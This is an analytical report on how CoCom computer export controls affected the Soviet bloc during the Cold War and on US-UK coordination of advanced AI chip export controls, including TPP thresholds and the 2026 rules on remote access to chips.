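| IBM 702 | Ural 4 | 1962 | 7 |
| IBM 1620 | Nairi 1 | 1964 | 4 |
| IBM 7094 | BESM-6 | 1966 | 4 |
| IBM System/360 | First Ryad models | 1972–73 | 6–8 |

Five pairs of machines are too few to show a trend in the Soviet lag, and the changes between them only partly fit an effective embargo. The lag grew from one year in 1955 to seven in 1962, after CoCom introduced its first computer controls in 1958, but it fell to four years by 1964. OTA instead attributed the widening of the early 1960s to Soviet designers having almost no contact with users, while American manufacturers worked closely with the businesses that used their machines. The Soviet military could have paid to close the gap but apparently chose not to.

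The CIA made two detailed estimates in the 1980s. In *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), it put the bloc about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow. In *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), it compared the first delivery dates of equivalent civilian products:

| Technology | American lead (years) |
|---|---|
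| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

First delivery dates understate the Soviet lag, because a factory that has delivered one working machine counts the same as one that has delivered thousands. The CIA added about four years to the mainframe lag to allow for numbers, quality and value for money. The gap in numbers was very large. DEC had installed almost 100,000 minicomputers by the end of 1981, while Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 a year of their main series by 1982. Non-communist manufacturers shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller.

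Other estimates fall in the same range. The CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985) puts the hardware lag at four to ten years, and the agency's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* cites Western experts who thought it was five to ten years or more. Time reported three to ten years. These figures may not be independent, since intelligence analysts and journalists may have consulted the same few specialists. Leese's *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (2023) describes a dissenting 1973 RAND report, which held that the Soviets had narrowed the gap through purchases, illegal transfers and espionage. The first Ryad computers appeared at about that time, which may have encouraged this view.

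### The decision to copy IBM

By the mid-1960s Soviet planners wanted a family of compatible computers, so that customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their programs. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 of 1965, was poorly designed, and factories made fewer than 1,000, according to Cappiello. Another Soviet computer, the M-2000, used the instruction set of IBM's System/360 but had faulty circuits.

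Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister of the radio industry, looked for a Western partner and in 1966 negotiated with the West German company Siemens and one of the British firms that later became ICL. The Council of Ministers preferred to follow IBM's System/360, even though IBM was unwilling to help. In December 1967 the Soviet leadership passed a resolution that made imports part of its computer plans, and it moved resources away from domestic research. The CIA dates the final decision to follow IBM to 1969, when five Eastern European countries joined the project. ICL's chairman was therefore probably too late when he told the British government in December 1969 that he could still win the Soviets over to System 4.

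IBM's design was the safe choice because thousands of customers were already using it, other Western manufacturers had adapted it successfully, and it came with a vast stock of programs. Much of the documentation was public, and Soviet organisations that had legally bought IBM computers could take part in SHARE, the users' group in which IBM's customers exchanged software. The CIA concluded that IBM's technical documents had helped the Ryad designers more than IBM's machines had. An embargo on finished computers could do little to stop the designers from getting those documents.

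The embargo may still have influenced the choice. ICL's System 4 was compatible with IBM's machines, so ICL was offering a similar design with the manufacturer's help. But in June 1969 Britain promised to export no know-how, which limited that help. This made a partnership with ICL less valuable and a design the Soviets could copy from manuals relatively more attractive.

Several Soviet specialists opposed the decision to copy IBM's System/360. Sergei Lebedev, one of the founders of Soviet computing, thought the country should develop its own machines, and the military considered foreign designs a security risk. Sulim warned that System/360 was already obsolete and that domestic research would decline. He resigned in 1970 and later said that, of the two possible paths, "we chose the wrong one".

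### What copying cost

According to OTA, the Soviet Union and its partners took as long to design Ryad, put it into production and adapt IBM's operating software as IBM had taken with the original, even though copying was supposed to save time. The CIA also reported that duplicating the operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

The Ryad designers' main difficulty was that their electronic components differed from IBM's. Much of System/360's behaviour depended on microprograms, the built-in sequences of basic steps that a processor follows to carry out each instruction. IBM had written these for its own circuits, which ran at different speeds from the Soviet ones, so the Soviets had to write new microprograms. Early buyers of the ES-1020, one of the smaller Ryad models, needed a software developer to correct the programs that controlled the flow of data. Many system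 commands remained in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

The larger ES-1050 had worse problems. Its designers chose very fast circuits that ran extremely hot, and mounted them on boards with twelve layers of wiring. American engineers seldom used more than four layers for a similar number of components, because every extra layer made a board harder to manufacture. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked. The CIA thought that Western articles praising multilayer boards had misled the designers, and that they had not noticed American manufacturers losing enthusiasm for the boards.

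Copying would also have kept the Soviets behind by at least the time it took to copy a chip and start production, even if they had been able to buy every chip on the day it went on sale. The CIA estimated in 1985 that a Soviet team needed one to four years to work out how to reproduce an American microprocessor once it had a specimen. Most of the Soviet copies that the agency dated had appeared three to seven years after the originals.

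The Soviet Union would not necessarily have done better with its own designs. It continued some of them, and this partial test suggests that Soviet engineers could produce original and powerful machines, but only in very small numbers. The Elbrus-1, a large scientific computer, resembled an American Burroughs machine of 1970 but was more ambitious, with up to ten processors working together. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories had built only five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979. Most of those known to one informant had a single processor, perhaps because the software to coordinate several was unfinished. The M-10, another Soviet design, may have been the country's most powerful computer in the late 1970s.

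### When Western technology arrived

A Soviet factory that performed badly even with imported technology suggests that the embargo was not the main obstacle. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The sale included enough documentation to build duplicate plants. The factory, in Yerevan, was handed over in December 1976. It was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

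This is good evidence that the embargo was not the only obstacle, though it comes from a single factory making a delicate product. The Japanese firm abandoned plated-wire memories in the year of the handover, so the Soviets had also bought a technology that was going out of use.

East Germany's ES-1040, built for the Ryad project, ran an unmodified IBM operating system and was somewhat faster than the closest IBM model. Its circuit boards were close to Western quality. By contrast, Hungarian users could not get an IBM program to run on a Soviet-designed ES-1020. East Germany and the Soviet Union were under the same CoCom rules, so the rules cannot explain the difference. Part of it was engineering skill, but the CIA believed that East German engineers had also benefited from access to technology in West Germany. To that extent, the comparison is evidence that Western technology helped a country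 able to use it.

The CIA did not expect freer trade to bring Soviet industry level with the West. In a memorandum written before 1975, it credited CoCom and American policy with keeping modern production technology from the Soviet Union. It predicted that if the Soviets could buy the equipment and know-how, they might by 1975 be able to make a computer suitable for economic data processing, but that it would be a copy of one the United States had mastered in 1964. By this estimate, they would have been eleven years behind even without the embargo. The forecast was too pessimistic, because the first Ryad model went into production in 1972.

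By 1985 the agency attributed the Soviet lag to rigid planning, secrecy that kept research groups from learning about one another's work, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers who had little reason to risk anything new. Soviet officials also feared that widespread computers would weaken their control over information. The agency's list of causes did not include export controls. In the same assessment, however, it warned that complete factories or detailed know-how from the West could narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily, so it evidently still thought that controls on production technology were worth having.

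The embargo had its clearest effect on the most powerful finished machines. OTA found that CoCom often blocked the systems that the Soviets most wanted and found hardest to make. It thought that under looser rules, Soviet buyers would almost certainly have found the hard currency, and imports would have risen sharply. These imports would have mattered a great deal to a physics institute or an oil survey, but they could not have equipped the whole economy. Soviet industry made 5,800 computers in 1966–70 and planned 20,000 for the next five years, whereas IBM alone was installing more than 1,200 System/360s a month in 1967. Tech Monitor reported that in later years Soviet computer purchases were still limited by a shortage of hard currency as well as by CoCom.

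### Diversion and its results

The Soviet Union also obtained embargoed computers illegally. Nobody has a reliable count, since successful diversions usually went unrecorded in the West. Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up* reported that the American government had seized several powerful machines on their way to the Soviet Union, including DEC VAX and PDP 11/44 minicomputers. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, list a 1983 VAX diversion among the cases that they say "directly boosted" Soviet missile and aerospace design. Only machines or parts that escaped seizure could have done so, and Galeev and Sastry do not explain how Soviet designers used them.

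DEC introduced the VAX in 1978, and late in 1984 the CIA still expected the first compatible Soviet machine to be a year away. A stolen VAX would therefore have given a design office several years' advantage over offices without one. It would have been less useful as a model for Soviet factories to copy, because the first VAX's processor filled 23 circuit boards. The CIA thought a later four-board version would be much easier to copy. Stolen software brought quicker gains, since even a novice could duplicate a program as soon as one copy arrived.

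The Soviet system wasted some of what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that ministries, factories and intelligence departments competed for the same Western products and often outbid one another. A truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. Industrial ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Because some of the effort went into obtaining the same thing twice, a long list of requests or acquisitions overstates the benefit to Soviet computing.

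The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale of machine tools, which made Soviet submarines quieter, came with expert help that buyers of smuggled computers usually lacked. The suppliers were still adjusting the tools' software at Soviet plants between 1982 and 1984.

### Did the embargo work?

Richard Perle thought history had vindicated the tighter controls of the Reagan years. In his foreword to Cropsey's *Safeguarding Defense Technology, Enabling Commerce* (2001), he described a document he saw at the Pentagon in 1981, based on a Soviet official's reports. It identified more than 5,000 Soviet military programs that depended on Western technology. Perle added that former Soviet defence officials by then freely admitted how important this technology had been.

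Perle's evidence shows that the Soviet military wanted Western technology and was getting it. That was a good reason to tighten the controls, but it does not show how much tightening them reduced the flow. The evidence also concerns technology in general, and his detailed example, the SS-20 missile, relied on Western presses, engine and nozzle technology, and heat-resistant materials. He did not mention computers. Some of the Russians who spoke to him wanted partners to help sell their aircraft, which gave them a reason to be agreeable. By 2001 Perle considered it "a fool's errand" to license computers, because they had become so powerful and so easy to buy.

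Leese also believes that the embargo put the Soviets at a disadvantage. He begins with a 1983 conversation in which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American Leslie Gelb that modern military power depended on computers and that the Soviet Union could not match American weapons for a generation or two. If Gelb remembered it correctly, this is striking testimony about the size of the gap. But in Gelb's account, Ogarkov blamed the gap on the Soviet state's inability to let its people have computers freely, not on the embargo. He said that catching up would require an economic revolution, and perhaps a political one.

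British diplomats doubted the military value of the controls by the early 1970s. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth*, Christopher Ewart-Biggs wrote in November 1973 that CoCom made Soviet weapons only marginally more expensive. His reason was that the Soviet Union could already do the West "fatal damage". His argument was strong for nuclear missiles. Soviet designers compensated for unreliable electronics by putting three computers on a missile where the Americans used one, and the CIA knew of no test flight that had failed because of the computers. The agency also believed that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects.

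His argument is weaker for weapons that need a lot of computing. The CIA was reasonably confident that a shortage of fast computers had delayed or limited Soviet work on missile defence and large command systems. But it could not name a cancelled project, and it attributed these effects to the computing lag as a whole. The embargo was only one possible cause of that lag.

Cappiello argues that policies on both sides widened the gap. In her account, Western governments relaxed their controls in the late 1960s just enough to convince Soviet leaders that they could import what they needed. The leaders then cut back domestic research and came to depend on suppliers who withheld the best technology. The timing supports her, since the resolution of December 1967 came within months of an American decision to license some production lines for simple computers to Eastern Europe. It is harder to show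 that cutting domestic research and relying on imports widened the gap. The lag was four years for the Soviet-designed BESM-6 and six to eight for Ryad, which used IBM's design, but it had already been seven for the Ural 4, before the Soviets adopted that design. The slow progress of Elbrus also suggests that domestic research would have run into the same manufacturing problems.

If Cappiello is right that Soviet leaders chose to copy partly because they expected Western supplies, the effect of the embargo cannot be fully separated from the effect of copying. Stricter controls in 1967 might have kept more Soviet designers at work on their own machines, but we can only guess whether those machines would have been better.

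Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but also that its results were mixed even in unusually favourable conditions. Both can be true if the aim was to keep the Soviet Union behind rather than to stop it from obtaining particular machines. On their evidence, the Soviets had more trouble using the technology well than obtaining it. That explanation fits the Yerevan factory and the CIA's list of causes better than Perle's account does.

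The evidence therefore best supports the claim that the embargo denied Eastern Bloc users many of the fastest computers and made production technology harder to obtain, which probably lengthened the lag in large scientific machines and disk drives. The embargo does not explain why Soviet factories made so few computers of any kind, or why so many of those worked badly. Nobody has shown how many years of the gap were due to the embargo, and the comparisons above are too rough to give a figure.

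### The cost to British firms

British manufacturers lost sales, but it is hard to say how many. ICL hoped to win £50–100 million of Eastern orders in five years, or $120–240 million at the 1969 exchange rate. According to the figures OTA used, Western countries sold the Soviet Union about $150 million of computers in the six years from 1972 to 1977, of which $44 million came directly from the United States and $106 million from all other Western suppliers. ICL's figure also covered Eastern Europe, and industry experts thought the recorded figures understated actual sales. The embargo also reduced those sales, so they are not a fair measure of what ICL could have sold without it. Even so, ICL would have needed a very large share of the market to reach its target.

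Some of ICL's losses had nothing to do with the embargo. A press cutting in the CIA's file from 1970–71 describes a dramatic fall in its sales to Eastern Europe, where it had 119 sales staff. The main reason given is that these countries wanted IBM computers because they were developing a similar range. ICL also faced competition from Siemens, the French company CII and the Japanese company Fujitsu, all from CoCom countries. ICL was selling about as much in the Soviet Union, with only 20 sales staff. Licences were its main obstacle there, so the embargo probably lost it the most sales in the Soviet market.

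Strict American controls also brought British firms some business. OTA found that Soviet buyers chose American suppliers only when their products were clearly better, because American licences were slow and uncertain. American companies had a much smaller share of the computer market in the Soviet Union than elsewhere, while British and French companies pursued Soviet customers more actively. If CoCom had ended in the 1970s, ICL could have sold larger computers to the Soviets, but it would have had to compete with an unrestricted IBM for those orders.

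The losses in chip-making are even less certain, since Ferranti went on to build a profitable chip business despite its 1971 warning. Figures for lost Eastern trade would also leave out what American re-export law cost companies such as Systime.

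## US-UK cooperation on advanced chips since 2022

The United States now uses its own export law to set most of the Western rules on selling advanced chips to China. Britain has a shorter national list of controlled chipmaking and quantum technology. The two governments coordinate mainly by matching parts of their lists, and the United States waives some licences for British buyers in return. American companies design most of the artificial intelligence (AI) processors in dispute, and a Taiwanese company makes them. Britain therefore has less influence over the rules than it had when ICL was building mainframes.

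### The American rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its first rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that were about as fast at AI calculations but exchanged data more slowly.

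The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the test of data exchange and relied on processing power and processing power per square millimetre of silicon. The second measure made it harder to replace one forbidden chip with several smaller ones. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling some chips just below the limit, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the American law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The 2023 rule required a licence to sell controlled chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the company wanted to use them, so a Chinese firm's London office would need American permission to buy one.

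American law also covers chips made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended this principle to more chipmaking tools in 2024. Britain objected in the 1980s to American claims over products with American parts, but the newer principle can cover products that contain none. Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI processors and had them made in Taiwan, cut back most of its Chinese operations in November 2023 and blamed the American rules.

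### Total processing performance

The American rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × M × L

M is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can theoretically do per second, in trillions. L is the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The formula doubles M because it counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. If a chip can handle numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest result.

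Manufacturers usually count the two operations separately in their specifications, so one can simply multiply the published speed by the number of bits. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 3.3 times the main control threshold of 4,800. The H200 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same result. Other chips compare as follows:

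| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 8-bit numbers | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 |

Like CoCom's processing data rate, TPP is a theoretical speed multiplied by a number of bits, and it leaves out memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP about half the main threshold. However, it could read from memory faster than the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia could no longer sell there. A processor running a finished AI model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was more useful for that work than one would expect from its TPP.

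### Which chips China may buy

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee reported that in 2025 American officials first required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, then in August let the company resume shipments in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The committee saw these changes as a sign of the uncertainty facing British firms that depend on American technology.

The United States relaxed its policy further on 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and officials seem to have chosen the limits to fit them, since the MI325X is only just below both. The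 B200 is still well above the TPP limit.

Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay orders in the United States, and it may ship to China at most half as many units as it has shipped to American users. For security, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre company Introl, adds that the chips are subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

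The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. American officials will still normally refuse permission to ship the same H200 from Britain to China. The testing requirement may partly explain the difference, because the chips have to go through an American laboratory anyway. But Paddy Ashdown complained in the 1980s that American companies were taking advantage of the re-export rules, and here the rule itself favours anyone shipping from the United States. An American company with stock in Britain would therefore be at the same disadvantage as a British one.

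### Britain's controls of 2024

On 1 April 2024 Britain added its own controls, which require a licence to export certain equipment, materials and components to any country. Cooley's *UK Introduces Export Controls for Emerging Technologies* (2024), another law firm's summary, lists electron microscopes, quantum computers and their parts, and machines for dry etching, which cuts patterns into silicon with reactive gases. It also lists masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. The controls also cover software and know-how for developing or making these items, including when it is sent electronically.

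The UK government said in its notice to exporters, *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), that Britain and "a number of like-minded countries" had committed to these controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless calls them unilateral in *UK Export Control Joint Unit Announces Export Control Amendments*. Both descriptions are fair, since no treaty or committee obliged Britain to act, but several governments were adopting similar lists under their own laws. Hogan Lovells' *New export controls* mentions Spanish and Dutch controls in 2023 and French ones from March 2024. The usual forum would have been the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it changes its lists by consensus and Russia is a member.

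Britain did not copy the American TPP threshold. This makes little difference to the trade in Nvidia's chips, because American law still applies to them after they reach Britain. The British list mainly affects what British firms and universities make or study themselves. The British government expected most of the burden to fall on a few quantum companies. Stephenson Harwood, a London law firm, thought the list might affect many more exporters and that some would not realise it.

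### Licence exemptions for allies with matching controls

The United States adopted similar controls on chipmaking, quantum technology and metal 3D printing in September 2024, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*. The rule began by requiring a licence for every destination. Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024) notes that this included Britain and Australia, even though the bureau had recently removed most of its controls on exports to both countries to support their AUKUS security pact with the United States. Officials would normally approve licences for close allies, but companies would still have to apply and wait.

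The rule also created an exception that avoids that wait, called Implemented Export Controls, which lets companies ship an item without a licence to a country that has equivalent controls on it. According to Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), the exception covers re-exports as well as exports from the United States. The bureau announced that countries could qualify by passing matching laws.

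Eligibility depends on both the item and the country. Dorsey & Whitney's *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* reproduces the bureau's first table, in which Britain and Italy were the only eligible destinations for metal 3D printers. Britain had adopted its controls five months earlier and was already benefiting.

Unlike a non-binding declaration, this arrangement gives allies a practical reason to adopt similar controls. But the United States decides whether another country's law is equivalent and can revise the table at any time. The exemption also covers only the newly controlled items, so it gives Britain no say over AI chips.

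The exception has not removed every obstacle. In June 2025, nine months after it began, Jonathan Legh-Smith of the trade body UKQuantum told the Commons committee that exemptions existed for allies but the controls were "still an obstacle". American partners sometimes proposed that a British firm run a project through a US subsidiary. His evidence suggests that companies may avoid foreign partners simply because checking the rules is troublesome. It covered controls in many countries and gave no figures, so it does not show how often the American exemption failed.

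### Britain and the diffusion framework

The Biden administration tried to regulate AI chips worldwide in its last days, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for exports to every country, with exceptions for trusted ones. It also introduced controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it.

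Britain was among 18 allies and partners whose companies could buy chips under a special exception, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The group also included the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan. Most other countries faced a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025–27, equal to about 50,000 chips as powerful as the H200. A British cloud company could also apply for one general approval to build data centres abroad, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the trusted countries, which gave Washington influence over where it built.

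Exporters did not have to follow most of the framework until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The older rules stayed in force. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, even at locations outside China.

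The bureau formally repealed most of the framework in November 2026, including the controls on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It restored the earlier licence requirements for certain groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Britain is in neither category. A British company can normally buy an H200 without an American licence, as it could have under the framework's exception, if it has no Chinese parent and does not plan to rent too much computing power to Chinese customers.

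### Data centres with Chinese customers

A company can use chips it does not own by sending its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in another country, which runs the programs and sends back the results. The chips themselves stay in the data centre. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power in this way was not an export. China could therefore legally rent access to chips that it could not import.

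The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 758 H200s or 333 B200s.

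For example, a British data centre that rented 500 H200s to a Chinese company would provide 7.9 million TPP, below the limit. With 1,000 chips, it would provide 15.8 million and come under the rule. Operators must count linked data centres that share work as a single system, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two connected sites.

The rule applies everywhere and continues after the sale. If an operator in Britain buys chips for local customers and later wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer, the change of use can require an American licence. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. The bureau also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. The rule resembles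 the American controls in the dispute over IBM's letter of 1983, which applied when computers moved from one British office to another, but officials now want to control who uses the machine as well as where it is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and mentions no consultation with allies. Foreign governments and companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

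The threshold is low compared with the capacity of a modern data centre, so it should catch the large blocks of computing power that companies need to train leading models. Identifying the customer will be harder. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary whose ownership is not obvious. Operators could also stay below the limit and let Chinese customers spread their work over several unconnected providers. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell how common these workarounds will be.

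Introl reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill is meant to bring rented computing power under export control by statute, which would give the bureau's new policy a firmer legal basis. In early December 2026, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

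### What Britain contributes

Britain's chip industry is strongest in design. Arm, based in Cambridge and mostly owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, licenses processor designs that other companies build into phones, servers and AI systems. British export law can apply to these designs because they are a form of know-how. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had not offered its most powerful server designs to Chinese customers because it expected both Britain and the United States to refuse export licences. SoftBank also bought Graphcore, another British chip designer, in 2024.

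British universities and companies also do advanced research on quantum computing and new semiconductor materials. The 2024 controls mostly cover this work. On AI, the British and American governments have agreed to develop the partnership between their institutes for testing advanced models. That partnership may help officials judge what a given amount of computing power can do, but it does not regulate chip sales.

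Britain is mainly a customer for the advanced chips used in data centres. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would deploy 120,000 advanced AI chips there, according to The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*, and OpenAI announced a British computing project called Stargate UK. Both were part of £31 billion of investment pledged by American technology companies. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges.

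Britain can also investigate diversion through its territory and review foreign takeovers of technology companies. In November 2022 ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to make the Chinese-owned company Nexperia sell most of its stake in a chip factory at Newport in Wales. But the penalties for some export offences are small. *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* raised the maximum fine in the lower courts for certain offences from £1,000 to £2,500. An advanced AI chip costs many times that amount, so the fine would hardly deter a smuggler, although courts can punish deliberate evasion far more severely.

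Britain has no factory capable of making advanced AI chips, and it does not produce the lithography machines or high-speed memory they need. The Newport factory makes simpler chips, mainly for controlling electrical power. If Britain banned exports of everything on its 2024 list, it could inconvenience foreign chipmakers and laboratories but could not stop production of the H200.

### Why the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan matter more

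The Netherlands has the clearest power to slow Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuit patterns on silicon. A factory without them can print fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times on older machines, but this takes longer and produces more defective chips. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls ASML's position a bottleneck. The Dutch government has never allowed EUV exports to China, and in September 2023 it also began requiring export licences for some older machines.

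Japan makes machines for coating, etching and cleaning silicon, and many of the chemicals that chip factories use. Its firms are the main alternative to American ones for several steps in chipmaking. If Japan had not restricted exports of these machines in July 2023, Chinese factories could have replaced some of the American equipment they could no longer buy. The United States therefore needed Dutch and Japanese agreement for its equipment controls to work, while British agreement was helpful but not essential.

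Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes chips to other companies' designs and can refuse an order before any chip exists. American rules take advantage of this. When a factory receives an advanced design from a company the United States has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI processor unless it can establish otherwise. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A British chip designer must satisfy these rules to have TSMC make its product.

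### What the joint agreements say

The two governments have signed several recent documents on technology, but only one contains a promise specifically about export controls. The White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025), operative from 8 May 2025, says both countries intend to work together on export controls, foreign investment screening and checks on suppliers of communications equipment. The text is not legally binding and does not name any chip, limit or procedure.

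The Technology Prosperity Deal, signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, is about promoting trade. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* commits the governments to promote American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". It includes a section on protecting research but has no clause on export controls. It is non-binding and was to take effect only alongside progress on the wider trade deal. According to Kirkwood, the technology deal stalled almost immediately over food standards, online safety rules and Britain's tax on digital services. Talks resumed in February 2026, but by late October they had only partly revived it.

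Britain also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, in December 2025. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Australia as the other countries that signed with the United States. The text, attached to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), does not mention export controls by name. The closest it comes is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each government to make its own policy.

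The declaration gained members quickly. The EU signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten new countries that week. Taiwan has only guest status, although it is important in making the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that the initiative had no licensing requirements yet. Signing does not protect a country from American licensing. Singapore was one of the first signatories, and eleven months later the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going there.

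No joint body reviews these sales. Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports, and governments have not created the successor to CoCom that some analysts want. The United States can still stop many sales by its allies, because its law covers chips made with American technology, but Britain has no similar power over American exporters. The United States did not need British consent to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026, whereas CoCom's rules would have required it for a sale of embargoed computers to China.

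## What the Cold War cases have in common and what carries over

Britain usually won approval for a disputed computer sale when its prime minister took up the case, but it never persuaded the United States to give up control over re-exports. The table compares the six main episodes.

| Item | American concern | British interest | Source of leverage | Terms agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
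| ICL computer for Gosplan, 1969–70 | Computing power above CoCom's limits | Eastern orders that ICL put at £50–100 million | Britain might export without consent; ICL needed American parts | Probably the general conditions of June 1969 | Sale approved, but the Soviet Union copied IBM's design |
| Two ICL computers for Serpukhov, 1970–71 | Nuclear weapons calculations | A sale of more than £5 million | Heath's appeal to Nixon; American objection and parts | Resident engineers and other safeguards | Sale approved |
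| Ferranti chip factory for Poland, 1971–72 | Mass production of chips for weapons | 1,500 jobs, by Ferranti's account | Britain hinted that it might license the plant alone | Nixon asked for Polish assurances but did not wait for them | Objection withdrawn; unclear whether Ferranti built the plant |
| Computer for TASS, 1978–79 | Soviet trials of dissidents | A possible order for a British firm | None used; Britain followed the American lead | None | French firms won the order |
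| New computer limits, 1982–84 | Small powerful computers, software, telephone exchanges | Sales of ordinary computers | CoCom needed every member's consent | Higher limit on power, new controls on software and know-how | In British law from July 1985 |
| American computers in Britain, 1983–86 | Diversion through Britain | Freedom to resell, and sovereignty | American supplies; Britain's 1980 Act | Advance consultation | American rules stayed in force |

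### What the disputes had in common

American officials disagreed about both the Serpukhov computers and the Ferranti factory, and both times Nixon decided in Britain's favor because he wanted an ally's cooperation. Technical evidence seems to have mattered less. In 1972 he allowed the French chip factory in Poland that he had refused a year earlier, although nobody had shown that its chips would be less useful in weapons.

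These disputes reached the top because they were unusually hard to settle. A British exporter did not normally need the prime minister's help.

In return for his consent, Nixon wanted British support for strict future controls. Britain interpreted such commitments loosely. In 1969 it had promised not to export computer know-how, but two years later it asked to let Ferranti teach Polish engineers to make chips.

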